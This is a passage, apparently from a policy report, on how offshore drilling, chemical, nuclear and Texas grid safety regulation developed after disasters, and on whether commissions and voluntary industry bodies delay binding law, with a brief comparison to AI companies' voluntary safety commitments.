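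The act changed where the money went but left the penalties and the rules for wells as they were. This helps explain why it passed. Oil companies would owe the same amount either way, and Republican senators from the Gulf could support it without voting to regulate their states' biggest industry. Restoring wetlands was a worthwhile use of the money, but the act also let states spend it on economic development and infrastructure, and the commissioners worried that much of it would be spent that way.

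The liability cap is a less clear failure than the report cards suggest. Congress has not changed the $75 million figure it set in 1990, but the same law lets regulators adjust the cap for inflation, and the Interior Department raised it to about $134 million in 2014 and about $168 million in 2023. The cap also does not apply to cleanup costs, or to a company that was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules. BP waived it anyway. The larger worry is a spill by a small company that could not pay the full damages even if it owed them. Raising the cap would not help unless Congress also required companies to prove they had the money or insurance to pay.

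### Why the Exxon Valdez spill led to a law

The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, dealt with the accident's causes. The tanker had a single hull, and its captain had been drinking, so Congress required double hulls and let the Coast Guard review and revoke licenses for alcohol and drug abuse. The act's other main provisions made companies liable for spills even without proof of negligence and financed a cleanup fund with a tax on oil, according to Isacks's law journal article *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later*.

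Isacks overstates the law's effect by crediting it with a drop in spills from almost 8 million gallons in 1990 to about 212,000 in 2009. Spills were unusually high in 1990, partly because the tanker Mega Borg caught fire and leaked off Texas that June, and large tanker spills had been falling worldwide since the 1970s. Still, requiring double hulls was a sensible response to a spill from a single-hulled ship, and the requirement has lasted.

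Passing a law was harder in 2010 for several reasons, the first of which was timing. The Deepwater Horizon exploded in the sixteenth month of a two-year Congress, whereas the Exxon Valdez had run aground in the third. A drilling bill that took seventeen months would not have been ready until September 2011, when a Republican House was trying to speed up drilling. Supporters had only until the end of 2010, and Congress spent much of that time on financial reform, the wider energy bill and the November elections.

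In 1989 Congress also had a proposal that members had argued over for fourteen years. In 2010 committees had to write rules for deepwater wells while investigators were still working out why this one had failed. The blowout preventer was on the seabed until September. Industry groups asked Congress to wait for the investigations, which was reasonable for rules on the design of shear rams but less so for rules protecting workers who report hazards.

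Dependence on oil cannot fully explain the different outcomes, because Alaska depends on oil as much as Louisiana does. The two measures also differed in who would bear the costs. Double hulls were mainly an expense for shipowners, and the oil kept flowing. Smaller oil companies said the 2010 bills threatened drilling itself. They warned that insurers would refuse to cover them without a cap on damages, which would leave the Gulf to a few giants like BP. Gulf legislators, whose constituents had suffered most from the spill, were among the bills' sharpest critics.

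The administration's emergency action added to their anger. In late May the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. A federal judge blocked the order in June, and the department issued a new one in July. The administration later estimated that the moratorium had temporarily eliminated between 8,000 and 12,000 jobs on the Gulf coast. Many people in Louisiana came to see the federal government as a second threat to their livelihoods. The House amended the CLEAR Act to lift the moratorium for companies that met the new safety rules.

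Public attention also faded as the pictures of the leak disappeared. Keith Jones, whose son Gordon died on the rig, made eight trips to Washington to ask for stronger rules. He told HuffPost that after BP capped the well in July, he met with congressional staff instead of members of Congress.

The parties were also further apart than in 1990, and the oil industry spent more than $146 million on lobbying in 2010. Both mattered, but the Senate committee still voted unanimously that year, despite the same lobbying. The delay in June and July and the decision to add other measures to the bill probably hurt its chances more.

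### What the Interior Department did

Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, had far fewer people to persuade than he would have needed to pass a statute. In May 2010 he signed an order to split the Minerals Management Service. A new revenue office took over royalties that October. A year later the rest of the agency became two bureaus. One handled leasing and environmental review, and the other, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), handled safety.

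The department also changed its drilling rules in stages. In June it sent companies notices, which take effect quickly, requiring independent checks on blowout preventers and new calculations of the worst possible spill. In the autumn it turned some of these requirements into a drilling safety rule, using an emergency procedure that let it collect public comments afterwards. Salazar lifted the moratorium in October, but companies could not resume deepwater drilling until they met the new requirements. They also had to prove they could contain a blowout, which took some of them months.

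The department's second rule that autumn dealt with management. It required companies to follow a previously voluntary program from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, in which each company identified its own hazards and planned how to control them. In 2013 BSEE strengthened the rule by requiring accredited outside auditors and giving rig workers more say in safety decisions, including the right to stop work they considered dangerous.

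Equipment also improved. By 2013 the Gulf had three systems for capping a runaway well that any company could use, and BP had a fourth. None had existed in April 2010. The industry paid for them, but the department would not approve deepwater wells without them.

Rules for the blowout preventer took much longer. BSEE finished the well control rule in April 2016, six years after the explosion. Oil Spill Commission Action had complained in 2013 that the White House was paying less attention and that proposed rules were being delayed there. The rule gave companies five more years to install two sets of shear rams on seabed preventers, and seven to install rams that could center the pipe while cutting it. The bill the House passed in 2010 had included the requirement for two sets of shear rams. A statute would also have needed detailed rules and time for companies to comply, but it could have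 set the agency a deadline.

### The well control rule under three presidents

President Trump ordered a review of the rule in April 2017, and BSEE issued a looser version in May 2019. It let companies test their blowout preventers every 21 days instead of every 14, and relaxed requirements on well design, cementing and real-time well monitoring. The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) described the revision as removing unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the agency had ignored the expert findings behind the original rule.

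In 2023, under President Biden, BSEE said its 2019 revision had "weakened certain safety provisions" and issued a new rule. Blowout preventers must now always be able to close and seal the well at the highest pressure the company expects at the surface. Remotely operated vehicles must be able to open and close each shear ram, according to Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October*. But the agency kept the 21-day interval, and Insurance Journal described the new rule as a revision of the Trump-era changes, well short of a complete reversal.

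Trump ordered another review when he returned to office in 2025. BSEE's proposal, published in the Federal Register on February 23, 2026, is very small.

| Subject | 2019 rule | 2023 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start investigating an equipment failure | 120 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Where companies send failure reports | An outside body named by BSEE | The outside body and BSEE | The outside body |
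| Qualifications of independent checkers | No need to send to BSEE | Sent with each permit application | Kept by the company, shown on request |

The agency expects these changes to save the whole industry about $434,000 over ten years, a tiny fraction of the cost of drilling one deepwater well. Sending failure reports directly to BSEE may help it notice a pattern sooner, but ending direct reporting would not bring back the rules of 2010.

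The 2019 revision left most of the 2016 rule unchanged, by BSEE's own account, and it kept the core requirements on blowout preventers. Isacks therefore went too far in arguing that inaction by Congress and the rollbacks of Trump's first term had in effect restored the old system of self-regulation. The case that the agency was lenient in practice is stronger. Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026), a timeline of the rule, notes reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers by the time it published the 2019 revision.

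Changing a rule takes the same drafts, comments and court challenges as writing one, which gives existing rules some protection. Trump's first review took two years to produce a final rule, and Biden's took two and a half. Other offshore rules are also under review. In August 2026 the administration proposed loosening the special requirements for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including those on relief rigs and containment equipment (gCaptain, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). But BSEE (2025) also listed a plan to update the safety management rule with a newer industry standard, which would add requirements for companies.

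### Putting the regulator back together

The breakup of the old agency had less protection because it rested on an order signed by the interior secretary. Harvard EELP's 2020 history counted the breakup among the reforms still in place, and it lasted almost fifteen years. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed another order, which took effect immediately. According to the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the new order merges the leasing and safety bureaus into one agency.

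According to the order, companies' operational failures, not the regulator's structure, caused the disaster; running two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems; and all the safety regulations remain in force. Royalty collection stays separate, so the merger does not fully recreate the Minerals Management Service.

This fairly describes what happened on the rig but is a weak argument for the merger. The commission blamed the companies for the blowout, but it also found that the regulator's mixed duties had made it a poor check on them. The new agency's director will be responsible for leasing the seabed and for stopping unsafe work on it, and under the same order, the agency must advance the president's policy of "energy dominance". Safety will depend largely on whether the people in charge of inspections can overrule those who want more production. Burgum gave the new director nine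 months to decide how the agency will be organized, including who has authority over safety enforcement.

In 2010 both parties had proposed to put the reorganization into law, in the CLEAR Act, Reid's bill and the Republican alternative. If any of these had passed, Burgum would have needed Congress to reverse the reorganization. The commission wanted to go further and create an independent safety agency inside the department. The agency's head would serve a fixed term, so that a new president could not simply replace its leadership.

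The European Union did write the separation into law. In 2013, largely because of the Deepwater Horizon, it adopted a directive requiring member states to prevent conflicts of interest between regulating offshore safety and handling licensing and revenue. Britain had already moved offshore safety out of its energy department after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

### Is offshore drilling safer?

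In 2013 the former commissioners called it an "undisputable conclusion" that drilling was much safer because of stricter regulation and lessons the industry had learned. They had few results to assess after three years, so they were mostly judging the new rules and equipment.

The country has not had another blowout like Macondo since 2010, but such blowouts were also rare before the reforms. The previous very large one in American waters was off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969. If nothing had improved and such blowouts still happened at random about once every 41 years, there would be a two-in-three chance of seeing none in the sixteen and a half years since the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

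Smaller accidents are more common and could reveal a trend sooner, but they are hard to interpret. The number of wells changes from year to year with the price of oil, and deaths are few enough that one accident can double the total. Serious accidents continued. An explosion on a Gulf platform in November 2012 killed three workers. In July 2013 a gas well blew out off Louisiana and set fire to a rig, though all 44 people on board escaped. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the industry had made progress since 2010, but unevenly.

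The best evidence of improvement is therefore indirect. Companies now need at least two barriers in a well at certain stages where Macondo had only one. They have tested equipment for capping a leak, and outsiders audit their safety systems. Congress raised the safety regulator's funding by 36 percent for 2012, and the Interior Department reports about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025. Each of these ought to make a disaster less likely or less severe, but nobody can say by how much.

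### How much a statute would have added

Agency reform achieved much of what a statute would have. Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator who co-chaired the commission, acknowledged that most of the safety provisions it discussed were regulatory matters (Efstathiou, 2013). He wanted them in law because he thought they were too important to leave to regulators alone. But a law would still have required the Interior Department to write the technical rules, and Congress is badly placed to specify how a shear ram should work. An agency can also correct mistakes in its rules and update them for new equipment.

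The commission's other recommendations show where the department's powers ran out.

| Recommendation | Who had to act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules for wells and blowout preventers | Interior Department | In force, after two revisions |
| Compulsory safety management | Interior Department | In force |
| Independent safety agency | Congress | Separate bureau from 2011, merged in 2026 |
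| Much higher liability cap | Congress | Raised only for inflation |
| Industry fees to pay for all oversight | Congress | Fees cover part of the cost |
| Protection for workers who report hazards | Congress | Not enacted |
| 80 percent of penalties for restoring the Gulf | Congress | Enacted in 2012, with wider uses allowed |

The drilling rules do fairly well as lasting safety reform. They are binding, they address causes that investigators identified, and most have survived three changes of party in the White House. But companies still lack some strong reasons to obey them, such as large fines and job protection for workers who speak up. Mine safety after Upper Big Branch has similar gaps. Offshore drilling compares favorably in one respect, because BP paid more than $20 billion to settle the federal and state governments' civil claims, which probably deters executives more than any fine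 in the CLEAR Act would have.

It is harder to tell whether the department's quick response made a law less likely. Some members of Congress treated it as a reason to do nothing more. John Fleming, a Louisiana Republican, agreed in 2011 that oversight needed to improve but doubted that a new law was the way to improve it. However, the Senate bill collapsed in August 2010, before the department had issued its main rules, and every major proposal that summer would have built on the breakup of the agency. The moratorium probably lost the bills more votes than any sense that the problem was solved did.

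Agency action may have mattered more in later years, after the emergency had passed. In 2012 Landrieu and Murkowski still maintained that a majority of senators would pass a drilling bill, and they blamed a few colleagues for refusing to debate sharing revenue with coastal states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says*. By 2013 neither chamber showed any interest in the commission's remaining recommendations.

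Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to investigate the merger (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Other members had been less concerned when the White House announced the plan in April. Some did not seem to have heard of it (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*, 2026).

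## Whether commissions and voluntary industry bodies delay legislation

While Congress argued over the Deepwater Horizon spill, President Obama appointed a commission to investigate it. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, later set up the Center for Offshore Safety to help companies operate more safely. Governments and industries respond to many disasters this way, partly because neither step requires a vote in Congress.

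Critics think commissions and voluntary industry bodies reduce the demand for a law. The public relaxes, legislators can say that someone is dealing with the problem, and the opportunity to pass a law is lost. If this is right, people should want less regulation after hearing about a voluntary effort, and laws should come later or not at all. Defenders think these bodies make a law easier to write, because investigators establish what went wrong and a voluntary code gives legislators a draft to work from. In that case, later laws should borrow from the commission's findings or the industry's code. Both views can be correct, since the same code can delay a law and still shape its contents.

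### Does voluntary action satisfy the public?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested the critics' view in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They told participants about modest voluntary steps companies had taken to reduce environmental harm, then measured how much government regulation participants wanted. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which is what companies try to arrange when they set up an industry body.

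Later experiments found much less of this effect. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) tested more than 2,800 Americans using real corporate pledges. Reading about Coca-Cola's plans to reduce plastic waste made no significant difference to support for a bottle deposit law. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from certain insecticides raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart thought the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with greater support.

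Kim and colleagues also repeated the insecticide experiment that had produced the earlier team's largest effect. An industry-wide pledge made no detectable difference to support for regulation across the full sample, and reduced it by less than 2 points among participants who had taken in the information. The replication covered only the general public, so it doesn't challenge the earlier results for activists and officials. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that corporate action could even increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics.

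However, the public may not renew its demand for a law when a voluntary effort proves weak. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults about plastic packaging or car emissions. Accusations that companies had exaggerated their environmental record lowered respondents' confidence in the voluntary measures but barely raised their support for regulation.

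None of these experiments took place in the weeks after a disaster, when public opinion may be easier to change. Still, a shift of 2 or 3 points would rarely determine whether a bill passes. The opinions of legislators and regulators matter most. Congress, for example, has not required background checks on all gun sales, despite overwhelming public support.

### Credit, delay and a ready-made rule

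Legislators who take up a cause want voters to give them some credit for the result. Druckman and Valdes (2018), in *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, showed state legislators and their staff an email from a constituent who wanted a $15 minimum wage. In one version, campaigners were lobbying legislatures, and in the other they were urging boycotts of companies. Respondents had an estimated 89 percent chance of expecting the legislature to get substantial credit for a wage increase if they saw the lobbying email, and a 73 percent chance if they saw the boycott email.

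The effect on what legislators said they would do was less clear. The probability that they said they were likely to sponsor a bill was 20 percent with the lobbying email and 15 percent with the boycott email, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures were higher than with an email that mentioned neither tactic. The boycott email made Republicans less willing to act. Only 9 percent of the legislators contacted responded. A boycott is also different from an industry code, but the problem of credit would be similar if companies appeared to be solving the issue themselves.

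Companies have their own reasons to regulate themselves before the government does. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad modeled a contest between companies, activists and a regulator. In their model, the option of self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also causes delay.

A voluntary standard also delayed regulation of offshore drilling. In the early 1990s, the Minerals Management Service considered making companies run safety management programs. The American Petroleum Institute published a voluntary standard in 1993, and the agency accepted that instead of imposing a requirement. When the agency proposed requiring parts of these programs in 2009, BP objected that voluntary programs "have been and continue to be very successful". The Deepwater Horizon exploded seven months later. Within six months of the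 explosion, the Interior Department made the institute's standard compulsory. It probably could not have acted that quickly if it had needed to write a standard from scratch.

For seventeen years, companies could cite the voluntary standard as an argument against a binding rule. The regulator was weak enough that it might not have finished a rule in the 1990s anyway. The department made the standard binding only after a disaster, when it used the standard's text for the rule.

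### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's voluntary program, Responsible Care, also followed a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Surveys found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could not restore its reputation alone. The industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to take part.

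The program had more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company told to reduce waste could comply by redesigning its production process or just by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and in the program's first decade the association expelled no company for falling short. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

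*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of factories' emissions that Congress created after Bhopal. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those of plants of similar size and type.

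Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than similar ones. After 1990, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. That lag was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the program did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Members may also have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

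Emissions are also an incomplete measure of Responsible Care, which was meant partly to prevent accidents. In a 2013 study, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that taking part in the program reduced accidents at chemical plants by roughly two-thirds. Companies may have cared more about accidents, which can wreck a plant and make national news, than about routine pollution.

Responsible Care did not stop Congress from legislating at first. In November 1990, about a year after the program began, Congress ordered federal rules on preventing chemical accidents. The industry had more success after September 11, 2001. A Senate committee unanimously approved a bill on security at chemical plants, but the trade association opposed it and pointed to a new security code under Responsible Care. The bill died, and Congress did not authorize federal security rules until 2006. Lobbying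 alone might have stopped the bill, but the code gave senators a respectable reason to oppose it.

### Why the nuclear operators' institute works

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Most researchers regard it as the best example of an industry policing itself. Its method has several steps:

1. Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and agrees to meet its standards.
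2. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch crews at work as well as checking records.
3. INPO grades the plant and gives the results to the utility's chief executive. It also tells the other chief executives how each plant did, at a private meeting.
4. Insurers take notice. The blogger Jack Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, writes in a post on Devanney's site that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.
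5. If a company still doesn't improve, INPO can go to its board of directors or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

Peer inspectors know where a plant's problems are likely to be, and a chief executive who gets a poor grade has to face people whose opinion he values. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then criticized the company's management to its board, and within months both the president and the chief executive had left.

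The utilities also had unusually strong reasons to watch one another. Federal law requires all of them to help pay for a serious accident at any one plant. They rarely competed for customers, so they could share information with little risk to their business. And an accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

People disagree about how much the NRC contributes. Devanney credits the shared liability and INPO's experienced inspectors, and has little respect for the NRC. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book is the main study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given its findings about a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO probably rarely needs to threaten to do this, but its members know that it can.

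Unplanned shutdowns at US nuclear plants became much rarer after 1980, and the country has had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because the NRC also imposed many new requirements in those years and operators gained experience. INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

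INPO did not replace binding rules. In 1980, Congress told the NRC to require emergency plans for nuclear plants, and the agency's other changes also went ahead. But the NRC now plans fewer inspections at power plants and has justified the change by citing the industry's strong safety culture, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). Participants in a February 2026 discussion, summarized in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), warned that recent changes had challenged the agency's independence. If INPO works partly because its members fear the NRC, weakening the NRC because of INPO's record could also make INPO less effective.

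Several new reactor companies have also been reluctant to join INPO, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). Start-ups compete for investors and customers, so they have less reason than the old utilities to share their mistakes with one another.

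### The Center for Offshore Safety

INPO officials met the oil spill commission in August 2010. Co-chairman William Reilly said the commission might recommend a similar body for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal). The commission recommended one in January 2011 and wanted it to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, because the institute lobbies against regulation. The institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organization that year.

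| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Parent organization | None; separate from the industry's lobby group | The industry's main lobby group |
| Membership | Every utility with a nuclear plant | Some offshore companies |
| Inspection | Its own teams, with staff from other companies | Audits by outside firms that each company hires |
| Pressure from chief executives | They learn one another's grades | No comparable grading |
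| Insurance | Very hard to get without membership | Does not depend on membership |
| Regulator behind it | NRC, which can shut a plant | Interior Department, which can stop work on a well |
| Published results | Plant grades stay private | Industry totals, without company results |

The center does have a regulator's backing, since the Interior Department approved it to accredit the outside auditors that federal rules require. Companies that stay out of the center must still obey those rules. But the audits mainly examine how a company manages safety, while INPO's teams spend much of their time watching people run the plant.

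A committee of the National Academies recommended in 2016 that the Center for Offshore Safety become independent of the American Petroleum Institute and that all companies working offshore join it. An oil company has less reason than a nuclear utility to insist on this. After the 2010 spill, BP paid most of the costs, and its competitors could drill again within months.

The drilling bills failed before the center opened, so it can't be the reason. It may have made later bills seem less necessary, but there is little direct evidence either way.

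### When commissions lead to reform

The political scientist Jordan Tama argues that commissions deserve a better reputation than they have. His *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) combines data on more than 50 American national security commissions with case studies and over 200 interviews. He found that commissions can be a powerful means of reform and are most valuable in a crisis, when politicians are under pressure to make changes but can't agree on which ones. A report signed by members of both parties gives them something to unite around. Tama wrote in The Wilson Quarterly (2011) that more than two-thirds of the commissions he studied were unanimous.

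In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, a chapter of the book, Tama explains why he expected two other features to help. One was appointment by the president or an agency instead of Congress, since officials are more likely to act on advice they asked for. The other was a narrow mandate, which makes it easier for members to agree and for a government to carry out their recommendations.

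The 9/11 Commission led quickly to legislation. It published its report in July 2004, in the middle of a presidential campaign, and the victims' families pressed Congress to act. In December, President Bush signed a law that reorganized the intelligence agencies and put a new director over them.

That law reorganized the government, as did many of the reforms Tama studied. His article *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* notes that such reforms often aim to integrate or centralize policymaking. Agencies may resist losing power, but they can't spend millions on lobbying or sue to stop a law, as companies can. An agency reorganization can also be a substitute measure, as it was after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Tama's findings are therefore good evidence that commissions can bring about change, but weaker evidence that they lead to binding rules for an industry.

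Research outside the United States has looked more at why politicians appoint commissions. In *Reflection in the shadow of blame* (2010), Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan used British data to show that short-term concerns about blame, media attention and the government's popularity largely determined whether ministers set up inquiries. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance*, a study of Chile from 1990 to 2022, argues that governments use expert commissions to manage blame but hold back when handing authority to experts looks too risky.

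An inquiry appointed for selfish reasons can still find out what happened, but the follow-up is often weak. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, found in 2017 that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries held since 1990. In the other cases, ministers could accept the recommendations without Parliament thoroughly checking whether they had carried them out.

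### Finding facts or gaining time

Outsiders can rarely prove why a politician appointed a commission, but they can look at its assignment. After the Parkland school shooting in February 2018, President Trump said he favored raising the minimum age for buying some rifles. In March he mocked politicians who respond to problems with committees that "talk, talk, talk". The next day, the White House referred the age limit to a new commission of four cabinet members, led by Education Secretary Betsy DeVos. In June, DeVos told senators that studying the role of guns was not part of the commission's job. Its December report opposed raising the age limit.

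The 9/11 Commission had five members from each party, none of them in the administration, and it had a legal deadline. It could also compel witnesses to testify, a power that a fact-finding commission needs most when a company or agency has something to hide. Congress denied the oil spill commission this power, although the House had voted for it almost unanimously.

A few signs are visible on the day a commission is appointed:

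- whether its mandate includes the cause people are arguing about
- whether its members worked for the government or companies under investigation
- whether it can compel testimony and documents
- whether it has to publish its findings by a fixed date
- whether legislators and regulators keep working in the meantime on problems that are already clear

Opponents of new mine safety legislation asked to wait for the Upper Big Branch reports, but the House never voted on a new bill after the reports came out. The request therefore looks more like a way to avoid a decision than a way to improve it.

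Resistance to a commission can also suggest that its opponents expect it to do more than delay action. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Tama argued for an independent investigation in *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. He conceded that a commission could let some Republican senators say they were doing something while they voted to acquit Trump. The House passed a bill to create one, but Senate Republicans blocked it with a filibuster in May. If they had expected a harmless report, they could have accepted the commission and gained a year.

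### What makes a substitute lead to law

Outside inspections, real penalties and a regulator with legal powers help a voluntary body make an industry safer, but they do less to make a law more likely. INPO has all three, and a body that works well may reasonably leave legislators with less to do. The danger is a body like the early Responsible Care, which had none of them but still gave companies something to show Congress.

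Publishing the results of a voluntary program makes it easier to pass a law later, because outsiders can find out whether the program has failed. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a statute already required companies to report their emissions. INPO keeps its grades private so that plants will be frank with inspectors. This may be good for safety, but it means Congress has to rely on the NRC to learn of a decline in safety.

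AI companies have made voluntary promises that outsiders can only partly check. In 2023 the White House obtained commitments on safety and security from leading developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 measures, using public information up to the end of 2024. On average they earned about half the available points, and most scored zero for protecting their models from theft. Some may have had good security they did not disclose, but then the public could not tell whether they had kept their promise. The AI accord of September 2026 raises the same problem of who checks compliance and who sees the results.

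The promises do not seem to have satisfied the public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that on average people preferred governments, rather than private bodies, to have authority over AI. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. The survey can't show whether support for regulation would have been higher without the voluntary promises.

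A deadline for Congress is the rarest feature and probably the most useful, because most post-disaster bills never get a final vote. Congress has used one for closing military bases, which members hate to do in their own districts. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission's list of closures takes effect after the president approves it unless Congress rejects the whole list within 45 days, so opponents of the closures have to find the votes. Congress has never rejected a list.

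Congress can't easily copy this for safety law, since it would first have to pass a statute giving a commission's proposals that force. But it has done something similar with agencies. In 1984 it banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste. The ban took effect in stages on fixed dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then, so companies that would normally have benefited from delay needed the agency to finish its rules on time. A law could treat a voluntary industry body the same way, by giving it two years to produce standards that a regulator accepts and imposing a stricter rule if it fails.

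## Recommendations nobody had to follow: the Texas grid failures of 1989, 2011 and 2021

Texas power companies got their safety advice from public investigators instead of an industry body, but they were just as free to ignore it. Cold weather shut down enough power plants to cause blackouts across the state in December 1989, February 2011 and February 2021. After each of the first two freezes, investigators identified what had gone wrong and recommended repairs, many of them fairly cheap. Texas did not require companies to protect their plants against the cold until June 2021, after that February's blackouts had lasted almost three days.

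The advice lost its influence gradually. Right after a freeze, owners fixed what had broken. With each mild winter, they had less reason to spend money on heaters and insulation, and employees who remembered the last freeze retired or changed jobs. When severe cold returned, the same kinds of equipment failed, and investigators repeated many of the earlier recommendations. Safety advice to AI developers could lapse faster, since their staff and systems change more quickly than a power plant's.

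### Three freezes

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. It owns no power plants, but it has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment. If too many plants fail, it orders utilities to cut off some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

| | December 1989 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest temperature in Dallas | −1°F | 13°F | −2°F |
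| Generation lost | 11,809 MW at the worst point | 14,702 MW at the worst point | About 34,000 MW on average for two days |
| Most demand cut off | 1,710 MW | 4,900 MW | 20,000 MW |
| Length of blackouts | Under 6 hours | About 7½ hours | More than 70 hours |
| Customers who lost power | No figure | 3.2 million | More than 4.5 million |
| Official deaths | No count | No count | 246 |
| Main causes | Frozen instruments | Frozen instruments and other equipment | Frozen equipment and gas shortages |
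| Main recommendations | Better winter protection at plants | Winter plans, inspections, insulation, power for gas sites | Compulsory winter protection for plants and gas sites |
| Action taken | Voluntary repairs, which lapsed | State law on emergency plans; voluntary federal guideline | State law and federal standards requiring preparation |

The 2021 generation figure includes plants that were out of service before the cold arrived, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two. The customer numbers also don't show how long outages lasted. In 2011 utilities could rotate outages among neighborhoods. In 2021 ERCOT needed such deep cuts that many utilities ran out of circuits to rotate, because they had to spare those serving hospitals and reserve others for automatic shutoffs. As a result, some homes had no power for four days.

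None of this weather was unprecedented. Dallas was about as cold in 1989 as in 2021, and Houston was colder in 1989, at 7°F compared with 13°F in 2021.

### Frozen tubes

Many of the failures began in sensing lines, the thin, water-filled tubes that steam power plants often use to monitor the pressure and water level in their boilers. The water in them doesn't flow, so it freezes easily. When it freezes, the instrument gives a false reading, and the control system may shut down a plant that is otherwise working. Insulation and electric heating cable can prevent this.

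Two national bodies investigated the 2011 blackouts: the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power sales, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. Their *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) compared the failures with those of 1989. Frozen instruments disabled or limited 34 generating units in 1989 and 61 in 2011. Of the units that failed in 1989, 43 were still in service in 2011, and 26 of those failed again. Ignored advice may not explain every repeat failure, because older units break down more often in any weather, but most of the problems in 2011 involved the same types of equipment as in 1989.

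After the 1989 blackouts, Texas's utility regulator, the Public Utility Commission, recommended better winter protection. FERC and NERC found that the recommendations "were not mandatory, and over the course of time implementation lapsed." In 2011, a generating unit at one plant shut down because its hydraulic oil was too cold. Workers had unplugged the oil heaters in the summer of 2009 and never plugged them back in.

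The 2011 freeze also showed how quickly plants could improve. Cold weather returned eight days after the main blackouts and winter demand set a record, but ERCOT did not have to cut off any customers, partly because the second cold spell was milder and partly because many plants still had their emergency repairs in place.

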